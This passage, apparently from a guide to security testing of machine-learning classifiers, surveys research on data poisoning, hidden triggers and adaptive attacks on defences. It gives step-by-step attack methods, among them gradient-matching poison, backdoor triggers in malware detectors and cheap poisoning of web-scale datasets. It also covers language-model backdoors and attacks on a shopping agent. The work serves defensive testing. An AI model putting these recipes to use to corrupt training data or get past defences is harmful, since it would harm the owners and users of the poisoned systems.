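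### Searching for the most damaging data

With SpamBayes and the simple detector, the researchers could work out by reasoning what to plant. For most classifiers the tester has to search. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, give the usual formulation:

maximise A(V, w*) over the planted data P, where w* = the weights w that minimise L(T ∪ P, w).

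T is the clean training data, L is the training loss, and A is the attacker's gain on a separate set of examples, V. If the attacker wants to make the classifier less accurate overall, V is a sample of ordinary inputs and A is the classifier's error on them. The threat model limits what the poisoned data, P, may contain. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another. The attacker can't judge a choice of P without knowing what the classifier would learn from it.

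Retraining the classifier for every small change to P would take far too long, so attack programs estimate how the trained weights would shift if a planted point moved slightly, then move the point in the direction that does the most harm. To save more time, they often run only part of the training. They usually find a good solution rather than the best one, so a better search might do more damage, as in an evasion test.

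*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* applied this idea in 2012. A support vector machine puts the boundary between two classes where it leaves the widest margin, and only training examples on or inside the margin affect the boundary. The attack copies an example, switches its label to the other class, and moves it step by step in the direction that raises the error on a validation set. In tests with pairs of handwritten digits and 100 training images, a single planted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

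The attacker in that study knows the learning algorithm and the exact training data. Knowing the data is usually unrealistic, but a real attacker could collect similar data and use it to plan the attack.

### What no learning algorithm can prevent

Some damage is unavoidable if the attacker can choose both the content and the labels of the planted data. Suppose a newsletter makes up 100 of the 1,000 messages in a training set, all labelled "legitimate", and nothing else in the data helps to classify it. An attacker adds 100 copies labelled "spam", so the algorithm now has 100 copies with each label. The data would be the same if the newsletter really were spam and the attacker had added the "legitimate" copies. Whichever label the algorithm chooses, it will be wrong in one of the two cases. The attacker has planted 100 of 1,100 messages, or 9.1%, and can cause errors on 10% of the mail.

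Kearns and Li proved the general rule in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). To guarantee an error rate below ε, an algorithm needs the share of malicious training data, β, to satisfy

β < ε / (1 + ε).

An attacker who controls a share β of the training data can force any learning algorithm to have an error rate of at least β/(1 − β). This minimum is about 1% when 1% of the data is poisoned and 25% when 20% is poisoned.

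This is a lower bound on the error, and a particular classifier may do far worse. The strongest dictionary attack used 1% poison and made SpamBayes misclassify 96% of legitimate mail, or nearly half of all mail. Most of that damage comes from the way SpamBayes learns, so a better method could in principle avoid it. The rule also concerns the average error, so a classifier with a 1% error rate could still miss every example of one rare kind of attack.

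### Testing the usual remedies

One remedy is to reject training data that makes the classifier worse. Nelson and colleagues called their version Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It trains one filter with the suspect message and one without it, then compares them on a set of messages with known labels. Nelson's later version repeats this with three different training sets and rejects the message if the average harm is far outside the normal range.

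RONI caught every dictionary message in these tests. It also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail, and when there was no attack it reduced the share of legitimate mail that the filter delivered from 97% to 95%. It missed most focused attacks. When the attacker knew half of the target's words, RONI reduced the share of targets misclassified only from 94% to 81%. A focused attack harms one future email, and the comparison set contains nothing much like that email. Since RONI judges messages one at a time, a tester should also try dividing a dictionary among hundreds of short messages that each do little harm alone. Testing whole batches might catch these, but the owner would lose the honest messages in every rejected batch.

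Nelson and colleagues also tried moving the filter's thresholds to compensate for the attack. The filter then never blocked legitimate mail, but it was still of little use because it marked almost all spam "unsure".

Another approach is to use statistics that a few extreme values can't shift far, such as the median instead of the mean. Rubinstein and colleagues rebuilt their network monitor this way and called it Antidote. Compared with the PCA monitor, it missed about half as many floods after the same poisoning and did almost as well on clean data. When the planted traffic grew by 2% a week, Antidote still missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks, while the PCA monitor missed over half. But the researchers had designed their best attack to fool PCA, and it was the weakest of their attacks against Antidote. They left open how well Antidote would withstand an attack designed for it.

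Robust statistics can also fail completely. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) examines two popular defences: replacing the average gradient in training with a geometric median, and limiting the size of each example's contribution. It proves that neither guarantees any resistance for linear or logistic regression, and that poisoners can manipulate the model arbitrarily. In its experiments, reducing the number of features helped under attack, though this also limits what the model can express.

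Owners often remove outliers before training, on the assumption that poison looks unusual. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) worked out approximate limits on the damage an attacker can do to a classifier protected in this way, and an attack that nearly reaches them. The results vary greatly between datasets, so a defence that works on one may fail on another. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks that place the planted points close together, so that they no longer look like outliers, and search only among points that the defence would accept. With 3% poison, these attacks raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24%. The same defences had stopped earlier attacks that were not designed to evade them.

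Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found a similar weakness in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. Their attacker maximises

α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection.

When α is 1, the attacker cares only about damage and plants extreme values. Lower values of α keep the planted points close to a clean model's predictions. Each point then does less harm, so the attacker plants more of them.

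The tests used data about loans, heart disease, house prices and energy use. One of the defences, TRIM, repeatedly fits a model and keeps the points that fit best. Of two others, one limits the influence of large errors and the other removes points with unusual gradients. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences gave worse predictions than no defence at all, because they removed clean data and kept the poison. In an artificial example, TRIM began to fail at about 24% poison, even though the researchers had given it the number of points to remove. By then the poisoned points had shifted the model so far that clean points fitted it worse than poisoned ones.

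These shares of poison were large, and the attacker knew all the training data, so the results are weak evidence about a spammer who controls 1% of a filter's mail. They are more relevant where data comes from many identical sensors, since an attacker who can break into one can often break into the rest. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence, BayesClean, which estimates how uncertain the model is and rejects points outside a band around its predictions. It did better than most other defences above 20% to 30% poison, but they tested it against the same attack, not one built to get past it.

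### Running the test

The results above suggest the following procedure:

1. Take the attacker's share of the data, and any control over labels, from the threat model. For text or files, limit the total volume too.
2. Set aside test data that somebody has checked by hand, and keep all planted data out of it.
3. Train the classifier several times on clean data, with different random samples and starting points, to see how much its results vary without an attack.
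4. Add poison at several levels. Nelson used 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. At each level, run the complete training process, including any step that removes suspicious data, and repeat it as often as for the clean version.
5. Start with simple attacks, such as false labels or stuffed messages. Then search for more damaging data, and add the condition that it must pass the owner's checks.
6. If the classifier retrains in use, simulate several rounds, with a little more poison in each. Let each version help to select or label the next round's data if it does so in reality.
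7. Report the errors for each class separately, with the average and the range over the repeated runs.

Testing three attacks at six poisoning levels, with five runs each, requires training the classifier 90 times. This is easy for a spam filter but may be too much for a large neural network, whose owner could test fewer levels, starting with the highest realistic share of poisoned data.

A small study by Khan and Abusager (2026), *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, shows why the repeated runs matter. They gave random wrong labels to some of 8,000 clothing images and retrained three classifiers at each level of mislabeling. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on 2,000 clean images.

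| Share of false labels | Logistic regression | Linear support vector machine | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.95% | 76.65% | 84.55% |
| 5% | 81.05% | 71.50% | 83.85% |
| 10% | 79.75% | 70.05% | 83.95% |
| 20% | 77.95% | 70.65% | 84.35% |

The random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, scored half a percentage point higher with 20% false labels than with 5%. With 2,000 test images, chance alone could easily produce that difference. Khan and Abusager used a single random seed, so their table can't show how much the results would vary between runs. The linear classifiers' losses are too large for chance to explain.

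Random labeling errors are also a weak attack because they are spread over all ten classes, which leaves the correct label by far the most common one for every type of clothing. Each class has about 800 training images, so an attacker who controls 10% of the labels could instead relabel every sandal as a sneaker. The classifier would then probably get nearly every sandal wrong, but its overall accuracy would fall by no more than about ten points. Relabeling only half the sandals would make the two labels equally common among them. Finding the damage would require measuring accuracy for each class, and a backdoor could leave even those results almost unchanged.

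## Testing for targeted poisoning and hidden triggers

An attacker can also poison a classifier so that it misclassifies only inputs the attacker chooses. Targeted poisoning may affect a single input, such as one photo. A backdoor affects any input that contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Ordinary validation misses both. The attacker's photo probably isn't in the test set, and even if it were, one extra error in 10,000 images would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. A backdoor may affect millions of inputs, but ordinary test images don't contain the trigger.

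### Poisoning one chosen input

In the simplest targeted attack, the attacker adds a copy of the target to the training data with a false label, which a large neural network will usually memorise. The attacker must control the label, and anyone who looks at the copy can see that the label is wrong. In a clean-label attack, every planted example has the label a careful person would give it, so the attacker can leave it on a website and wait for someone to collect it.

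Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this by feature collision. The inner layers of a neural network turn an image into a list of numbers, and the last layer classifies the image from this list much as a linear classifier would. Suppose the attacker wants the network to mistake one photo of a fish, t, for a dog. Starting from a photo of a dog, b, the attacker searches for an image x that minimises

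‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f gives the list of numbers. The first term brings the poison close to the fish inside the network, and the second keeps it looking like the dog. The constant β balances the two. A person labels the result "dog". Training then moves the boundary to put the poison on the dog side, and the fish usually ends up there too.

The attacker needs to know the inner layers and their weights but not the rest of the training data. This is realistic for transfer learning, in which a developer downloads a published network and retrains only its last layer. Shafahi and colleagues used 900 images of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned image (0.06% of the training set). They repeated the attack for each of 1,099 test images, and it succeeded every time. Overall accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and never by more than 0.4.

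The perfect success rate is partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit almost any set of labels. The attack was much harder when the researchers retrained every layer, because training changed the earlier layers in a way that moved the poison back among ordinary images of its class. In that setting, attacks using about 50 poisons, each overlaid with a faint copy of the target, succeeded up to 60% of the time.

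### Matching the gradient

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a clean-label attack that works on networks trained from scratch. If an attacker could add the target with a false label, its gradient would steer the weights towards the error during training. The attack alters correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction:

1. Take a trained network, ideally of the same design as the victim's.
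2. Choose some training images from the class that the network should mistake the target for.
3. Shift, crop and flip these images at random, as the victim's training program probably will.
4. Compute 1 − cos(g, h), where g is the gradient for the target with the false label and h is the sum of the gradients for the chosen images. The result is zero when the two point the same way.
5. Adjust the pixels to reduce this number, keeping every change within a small limit, and repeat for 250 steps.
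6. Start again from other random changes, eight times in all, and keep the best set.

The attacker must be able to alter these training images, but doesn't need to know the victim's starting weights or the order of the training data. On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues altered 0.05% of the images, changing colour values by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A newly trained network then misclassified the target 80% of the time. They say such attacks cause no noticeable loss of validation accuracy. Preparing the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for an earlier method.

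They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model without revealing its design. The attack still had an effect, but a much weaker one. With 0.1% of the images poisoned and pixel values changed by up to 32, the model ranked the attacker's label first in one run out of five and in its top five in every run.

### Planting a trigger

With a backdoor, the attacker doesn't have to choose the target in advance but must be able to add the trigger to inputs later.

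*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers an attacker who trains the whole network for a customer. The network is very accurate on the customer's validation data but errs on inputs that the attacker has chosen. An attacker who controls only some of the training examples and their labels can get a similar result, for example by adding a small pattern to random images and labelling them all "bird". The network then learns to classify images with that pattern as birds.

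Poisoning a small share of the training data is often enough for an attack to succeed. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which studies models of program code, reports that every attack it tried succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned. It adds that developers could be misled into preferring the poisoned model, so a tester who compares ordinary scores may not only miss the poisoning but also choose the poisoned model.

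An attacker who does not control the labels can try adding the pattern only to images that really show the target class, but this usually fails. When Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested it in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one class, even at a poisoning rate of 25%. The network could already recognise a bird from its shape, so it could fit the training data without learning the pattern. Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds slightly harder to recognise before adding the pattern, for example with projected gradient descent, the evasion method described earlier. They also put the pattern in all four corners so that it would survive the cropping and flipping common in training. A later re-creation of an early version of this attack succeeded 86% of the time with 500 poisoned images out of 50,000, or 1%.

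### A backdoor in a malware detector

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates an attack on malware detectors in which the attacker controls no labels. Security companies often get training files from services that accept uploads from anyone and label each file by running several antivirus programs. The attacker uploads harmless programs that share an unusual combination of feature values, and the antivirus programs correctly label them harmless. A detector trained on these files learns to treat the combination as a sign of harmless software. The attacker then gives malware the same combination to evade the detector.

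To choose the combination, the researchers used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a classifier's score. Their main dataset, EMBER, has 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, each described by 2,351 features. With 6,000 poisoned files (1%) and a trigger of eight features, a detector based on decision trees caught less than 3% of the triggered malware that a clean detector had caught. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average. When 0.25% of the training files were poisoned, the best attack still got more than half of the triggered malware past the detector.

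These results come from editing feature values directly. The attacker had far less freedom with real files, as in the evasion tests on PDF files. The researchers could reliably set only 17 features in arbitrary Windows programs, and with 1% poison the detector still caught about 56% of the triggered malware. Doubling the poison restored the attack to roughly its original strength. Adding the trigger also broke some of the malware, and only 61% to 66% of the altered samples still did harm in a test environment.

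The attacker needs to know which features the detector computes but doesn't need access to the detector itself. A trigger that was designed on a different type of model and could set any feature reduced detection of triggered malware by about 82 percentage points. This attack fits the threat model of the laptop malware detector described earlier.

### Why many results weakened

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced the original experiments for several attacks as closely as they could, then tested the attacks under a shared set of conditions. The table shows their results for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images (1%) and each colour value changed by at most 8.

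| Attack | Success in the original set-up | Success under common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope, which surrounds the target with several poisons | 88% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 2.7% |
| Gradient matching | not re-created | 26.0% |

The original experiments differed in ways that helped the attacker. Some used old or unusually narrow networks, and several retrained a network on the same data it was first trained on. None of the re-created set-ups randomly cropped or flipped the training images. Adding this routine step cut the success rate of feature collision to 51% and that of convex polytope to 19%. Some of the supposedly clean images were also visibly distorted, including one of a cat that was unrecognisable.

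Targeted attacks can also depend on the exact target image. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image left to right, the feature collision attack succeeded only 7% of the time. An attacker who wants a camera to overlook a particular car would have a similar difficulty, because the car looks slightly different in every image.

The benchmark still shows that poisoning can do harm. Gradient matching worked about a quarter of the time. Bullseye Polytope, a later attack related to feature collision, succeeded 85% of the time when only the last layer was trained and the attacker knew the inner layers. Its success rate fell to 8.5% against networks the attacker hadn't seen. A tester should therefore use the owner's real training program, and give the attacker access to the inner layers if the owner took them from a public source.

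A test also needs enough trials to estimate the attack's success rate reliably. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials for most tests. They chose targets and classes at random because some pairs of classes are much easier to attack than others. For a measured success rate of 26%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points with 100 trials and 14 with 10.

### Getting poison into the data

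All these attacks assume that the poison reaches the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could get it into very large training sets.

Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. Anyone who buys such a domain can replace its pictures for everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. They bought a few domains and, without serving any poisoned pictures, recorded over 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

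The buyer can't change the captions but can choose domains whose captions already contain the right words. In a simulation, replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. Replacing the same number made a safety filter wrongly flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

Attackers can poison Wikipedia data in a different way, by timing their edits. Developers train models on copies of Wikipedia, which Wikipedia makes on fixed dates, copying the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can estimate when Wikipedia will copy an article, usually to within about 30 minutes, and make a false edit just before. Volunteers may soon undo the edit, but it remains in the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, though bans and limits on editing would probably stop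 anyone from reaching that figure. The median estimate for other languages was 8.2%.

Expired domains give attackers cheap access to the datasets, but checks on two of the datasets found no evidence that anyone had already used such domains to attack them.

Poison can also enter later, through the smaller datasets that developers use to adapt a finished model, or through the model file. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and saved copies of models can make coding agents, which write and run software, execute an attacker's code. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that requires editing fewer than ten neurons. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that the technique is called Lazarus and requires no retraining.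 These attacks target agents, but an owner who downloads a ready-made classifier has a similar problem, because inspecting the training data can't reveal later changes to the model file.

### Number or share

Most poisoning studies state the attacker's budget as a share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish to each training set. They trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

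Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it when their training text included 250 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share more than 20 times smaller, but the attack was about equally effective.

This can happen in SpamBayes, the spam filter described earlier. If an attacker invents a word and plants it in ten messages labelled "legitimate", the word's score falls from 0.5 to 0.045. The score falls by the same amount whether the filter has trained on a thousand other messages or a million, because none of them contain the word. A common word such as "meeting" appears in more genuine messages as the training set grows, so with 100 times as much mail, an attacker would need about 100 times as many messages to have the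 same effect.

It may therefore be better to set the poisoning budget as a number of examples for a rare trigger, and as a share of the training data for an attack on common features. Neural networks are more complicated, but a second experiment by Souly and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained an existing language model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, a task similar to a classifier's choice between two answers. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

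The study covers only simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which safety training failed to remove backdoors, but the Anthropic researchers had not planted them in the first stage.

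It is uncertain whether 250, or any fixed number, applies to malware detectors or image classifiers. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, and their attacks' success showed no consistent trend. That is a good reason not to state the share alone, but it doesn't show that the number of poisoned examples needed is constant. The stealthier triggers of Severi and colleagues consist of values found in many real programs, so more clean data might well weaken them.

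A tester can find out whether more clean data protects a given classifier by doubling the clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. If the attack works as well as before, the extra data offers no protection. Limiting poisoned files to 0.1% of the training set would then be misleading, since that allows 600 files in a set of 600,000 but 10,000 in a set of ten million.

### Checking where the data came from

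The first check uses a provenance record, which lists who supplied each example, when it arrived and who labelled it. If the record includes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, the owner can detect any later change to that file. Checking hashes stops the attack through expired domains. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined now include hashes of their images.

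Hashes also reject harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the others had probably just been resized or saved again. A more tolerant hash would accept them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it. Waiting a day before finalising each copy of Wikipedia, and including corrections made in the meantime, would catch about 90% of the edits that editors eventually undo. Waiting five minutes would catch 50%.

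Provenance records, like the digital signatures mentioned earlier, are no help if an example was malicious from the start, but they make it easier to remove everything from a supplier who later proves dishonest.

A tester can also look for wrong labels. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to check a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which were poisoned and mislabelled. They ranked the images by how strongly each label disagreed with the classifier's prediction. The top 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, enough for someone inspecting them to discover the attack. This check relies on wrong labels, which clean-label attacks avoid.

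### Looking for unusual groups

Poisoned examples with correct labels may still look unusual inside the trained network. The spectral test uses this:

1. Train the classifier on the suspect data.
2. For each class, record the list of numbers that an inner layer produces for every example.
3. Subtract the class average and find the direction in which the lists vary most.
4. Score each example by how far it lies along that direction, and remove those with the highest scores.
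5. Retrain on the rest.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), which introduced the test, reports that it often removed every poisoned example. After retraining, the error rate on triggered inputs was within 1% of a clean network's. But *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisons that defeat the test. They contain no visible trigger, and the network's internal representations of them resemble those of ordinary images of their class. For most pairs of classes, the test found none of the 100 poisoned images among 800, even though the researchers had specified which class to examine.

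Clustering similarly looks for a tight group of examples that share a trigger. Severi and colleagues compared it with the spectral test and with an isolation forest, which looks for examples that are easy to separate from the rest. They tested whether each method could find 6,000 poisoned files in the decision-tree detector's training data, which also contained about 300,000 harmless programs. They used two triggers, one made of rare feature values and the other of values that often occur together in harmless programs.

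| Method | Rare values: poisons removed | Rare values: harmless files removed | Common values: poisons removed | Common values: harmless files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 204 | 8,927 |
| Clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Spectral test | 962 | 45,000 | 328 | 45,000 |

The spectral test removed 15% of the harmless files and 16% of the poisons with rare values, so it did hardly better than deleting files at random. Against the trigger made of common values, none of the three methods clearly beat random deletion, and two did worse. The isolation forest's perfect result depended on limiting it to the 32 most important features. With all the features, it found only about 1% of the poisons.

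Common values make the trigger harder to find but less effective. With them, the detector still caught 83% of the triggered malware, compared with 59% with rare values.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A tester who has only the finished model can search it for a trigger. For each class, the tester looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign many different inputs to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, that change may be a planted trigger. The Neural Cleanse method works this way.

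The method assumes the trigger is small. A large or faint pattern spread over the whole image may not stand out. The method also compares many classes with each other, so it suits image recognisers better than a malware detector with only two classes. For programs, the search may produce feature values that no working file could have.

The owner of a downloaded model can compare the file's hash with the one from the original publisher, which reveals later tampering but not a dishonest publisher. Microsoft also found that the most capable AI agents could spot the unusual weights left by its edits to a few neurons. This check is promising for that type of backdoor, but agents might not recognise a rule that the model learned gradually from poisoned data.

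*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that no method can detect backdoors without some assumption about the data or the attack. Suppose that in a spam filter's training set, every message containing the word "dahlia" is legitimate. An attacker may have planted the word, or several users may subscribe to a gardening newsletter. The training data could be identical in both cases. A negative result from a detection method therefore rules out, at most, the kinds of backdoor that the method assumes.

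### Planting known poisons

The owner can find out how well the checks work by planting poison deliberately, in a separate copy of the data and with models that nobody will use. The procedure is the general poisoning test described earlier, with these additions:

1. Plant several types of poison, including a conspicuous trigger and one made of common feature values. For targeted poisoning, choose the targets at random.
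2. Besides accuracy on ordinary inputs, measure the share of triggered inputs that get through among those the clean classifier caught.
3. Have someone who doesn't know which examples are planted run the detection methods. Record the shares of poisoned and clean examples that each method removes.
4. Retrain on what is left and repeat the measurements in step 2.

The last step matters because removing most of the poison may not remove the backdoor. In the test with rare values, clustering removed 64% of the poisoned training files and a third of the harmless ones, but the retrained detector still missed about a quarter of the malware containing the trigger.

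The detection rate applies only to the poisons the tester planted. An owner who tested only poisons made from rare values would have concluded that the isolation forest finds every poison, when it finds 3% of those made from common values.

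## Checking a defence with adaptive attacks and proofs

A defence can stop every attack its designer tried and still fail against someone who knows how it works. The data sanitisation methods described earlier stopped known poisoning attacks but failed when researchers placed poisoned points where the methods would accept them. Testing a defence therefore requires an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence.

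An adaptive attack, like any other, gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate gives a lower bound, because it proves that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction.

### Defences that mislead the gradient

White-box attacks usually follow the gradient. A defence that makes the gradient useless will stop them, even if the classifier is no harder to fool than before.

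The two-feature linear classifier from earlier, with weights of 3 and −4 and an input that scores 2, shows how this happens. Suppose its owner adds a cleaning step that rounds each feature to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a feature now usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent cannot find a direction in which to change the input. But if the features are already whole tenths, rounding leaves a change of 0.3 intact, so lowering the first feature by 0.3 and raising the second by 0.3 still takes the score from 2 to −0.1.

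Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for this effect in new defences for image classifiers. They took the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that argued for white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on misleading gradients. The researchers found three causes and a way around each:

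| Why the gradient is useless | Example | How to attack anyway |
|---|---|---|
| One step has no gradient, or a wrong one | Rounding the pixel values | Run the real step on the input, but compute the gradient as if the step left the input unchanged |
| The defence is random | Shifting each image by a random amount | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A long chain of computation makes the gradient vanish or explode | A program that cleans the image in many rounds | Search only among images that the cleaning leaves unchanged |

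The first method is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If g is the cleaning step, f is the classifier, and g(x) is close to x, then

gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, taken at the point g(x).

In the rounding example, this recovers the original weights of 3 and −4, which give the attacker the direction of the successful change. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

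Athalye and colleagues used each paper's own threat model and budget. They completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the seventh. Without any additional adversarial training, the six had between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack. The two defences that did not obscure the gradient were both forms of adversarial training. One was Mądry and colleagues' method, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted its designers' claims.

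### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no designers ran adaptive attacks on their own defences in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences to find out whether this had solved the problem.

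They chose defences that each illustrated a different idea, and reported on all of them. For each defence, they read the paper and the source code, wrote down guesses about why it might fail, and built an attack to test those guesses. If the attack failed, they used what they learned to design another.

The researchers' adaptive attacks got past all thirteen defences and cut accuracy far below what the original papers had reported. Most of the defences added no robustness. Twelve of the thirteen design teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. The result shows that a paper's own adaptive test is weak evidence of robustness, even after expert review. It doesn't show that every published defence fails, because the researchers did not choose the thirteen at random.

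The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues describe several common mistakes in those papers:

- Some designers reused an adaptive attack that had defeated an older defence, without changing it to suit the new one.
- Some attacks maximised a loss that was a poor measure of success. Even a perfect search could then end at an input that the classifier still got right.
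- Some attacks tried to deal with every part of a complicated defence, when defeating one or two parts would have been enough.
- Many designers combined their defence with adversarial training but used a weak attack in the training. The combination was often less robust than adversarial training alone.

The k-Winners-Take-All defence was designed to destroy the gradient. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input can make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues recommend the black-box methods described earlier when the loss is hard to differentiate. To get past detectors of altered images, they often made the network's internal activations for the altered image resemble those for an ordinary image of another class. Feature collision uses the same idea to poison training data.

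Adaptive tests of language-model filters had a similar outcome. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past many published defences against harmful requests and planted instructions.

### Cleaning images for a shopping agent

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attacker can gain by knowing the defence. It tests an AI agent that looks at a web-shop page with five product photos and picks the product its user asked for. A dishonest seller alters the photo of a different product so that the agent picks that one. The seller can change each colour value by up to 64 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable. The defence cleans the page's image before the agent sees it.

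One cleaning method is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. When the attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence, the agent with JPEG compression at quality 60 picked the right product on 40.0% of 60 attacked pages. When the attacker optimised the attack through the compression, using BPDA for the steps that have no gradient, accuracy fell to 8.3% (5 pages). With so few pages the figures are rough, but their 95% intervals (28.3% to 51.7% and 1.7% to 16.7%) do not overlap.

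The second attack started from the first one's result and ran for 60 more steps, so some of the drop may come from the longer search. A tester can check how much by also running the attack that ignores the defence for 60 more steps.

Diffusion purifiers resisted attacks better. They add random noise to the image, then use an image-generating model to remove the noise and, ideally, the attacker's changes.

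| Defence | Accuracy lost on unaltered pages | Accuracy, attacker unaware of the defence | Accuracy, attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion purifier | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same purifier with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The figures for the purifiers are uncertain because the purifiers use random noise and the attack averaged only two random draws at each step. A more thorough attack might succeed more often. Lin and colleagues treat these results as upper bounds.

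Keeping a defence's exact settings secret would not help much if the attacker can guess their range. In another test, with smaller changes to photos that contained text, the defence used JPEG quality 20. Accuracy was 70.6% when the attacker prepared for qualities from 60 to 95, and fell to 58.5% when the attacker also prepared for qualities down to 10.

### Signs that the attack is at fault

An attack can fail because the defence is good or because the attack is bad. The table lists four signs that prove the attack is bad or at least make it likely. The first two come from Athalye and colleagues' list, and the third combines several of their checks.

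| Result | Why it is suspicious | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The attack fails on some inputs even with an unlimited budget | With no limit, the attacker could replace the input with one from another class, so success should reach 100% | Look for a fault in the attack's code, loss or gradient |
| A black-box attack does better than a white-box one | A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so the gradient is probably misleading | Approximate the faulty step, or average over the randomness |
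| More steps or a larger budget do not help | The search is probably stuck | Change the step size, the loss and the starting points |
| An adaptive attack does no better than a naive one | The attack may be aimed at the wrong part of the defence | Disable parts of the defence one at a time to see which one stops the attack |

The third sign needs care, because a search that has already found the best attack also doesn't improve with more steps. Going from one step to twenty should usually help, as it did against Hummel and colleagues' digit recogniser. Going from 60 to 180 steps, as Lin and colleagues did to check their attack, should change little if 60 were enough. If many different starting points lead to about the same loss, the search has probably finished, but if a single large step beats twenty small ones, something is wrong.

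Another check that takes little compute is to try 100,000 random changes within the budget. Random changes rarely fool a classifier, so if they succeed where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack is not working.

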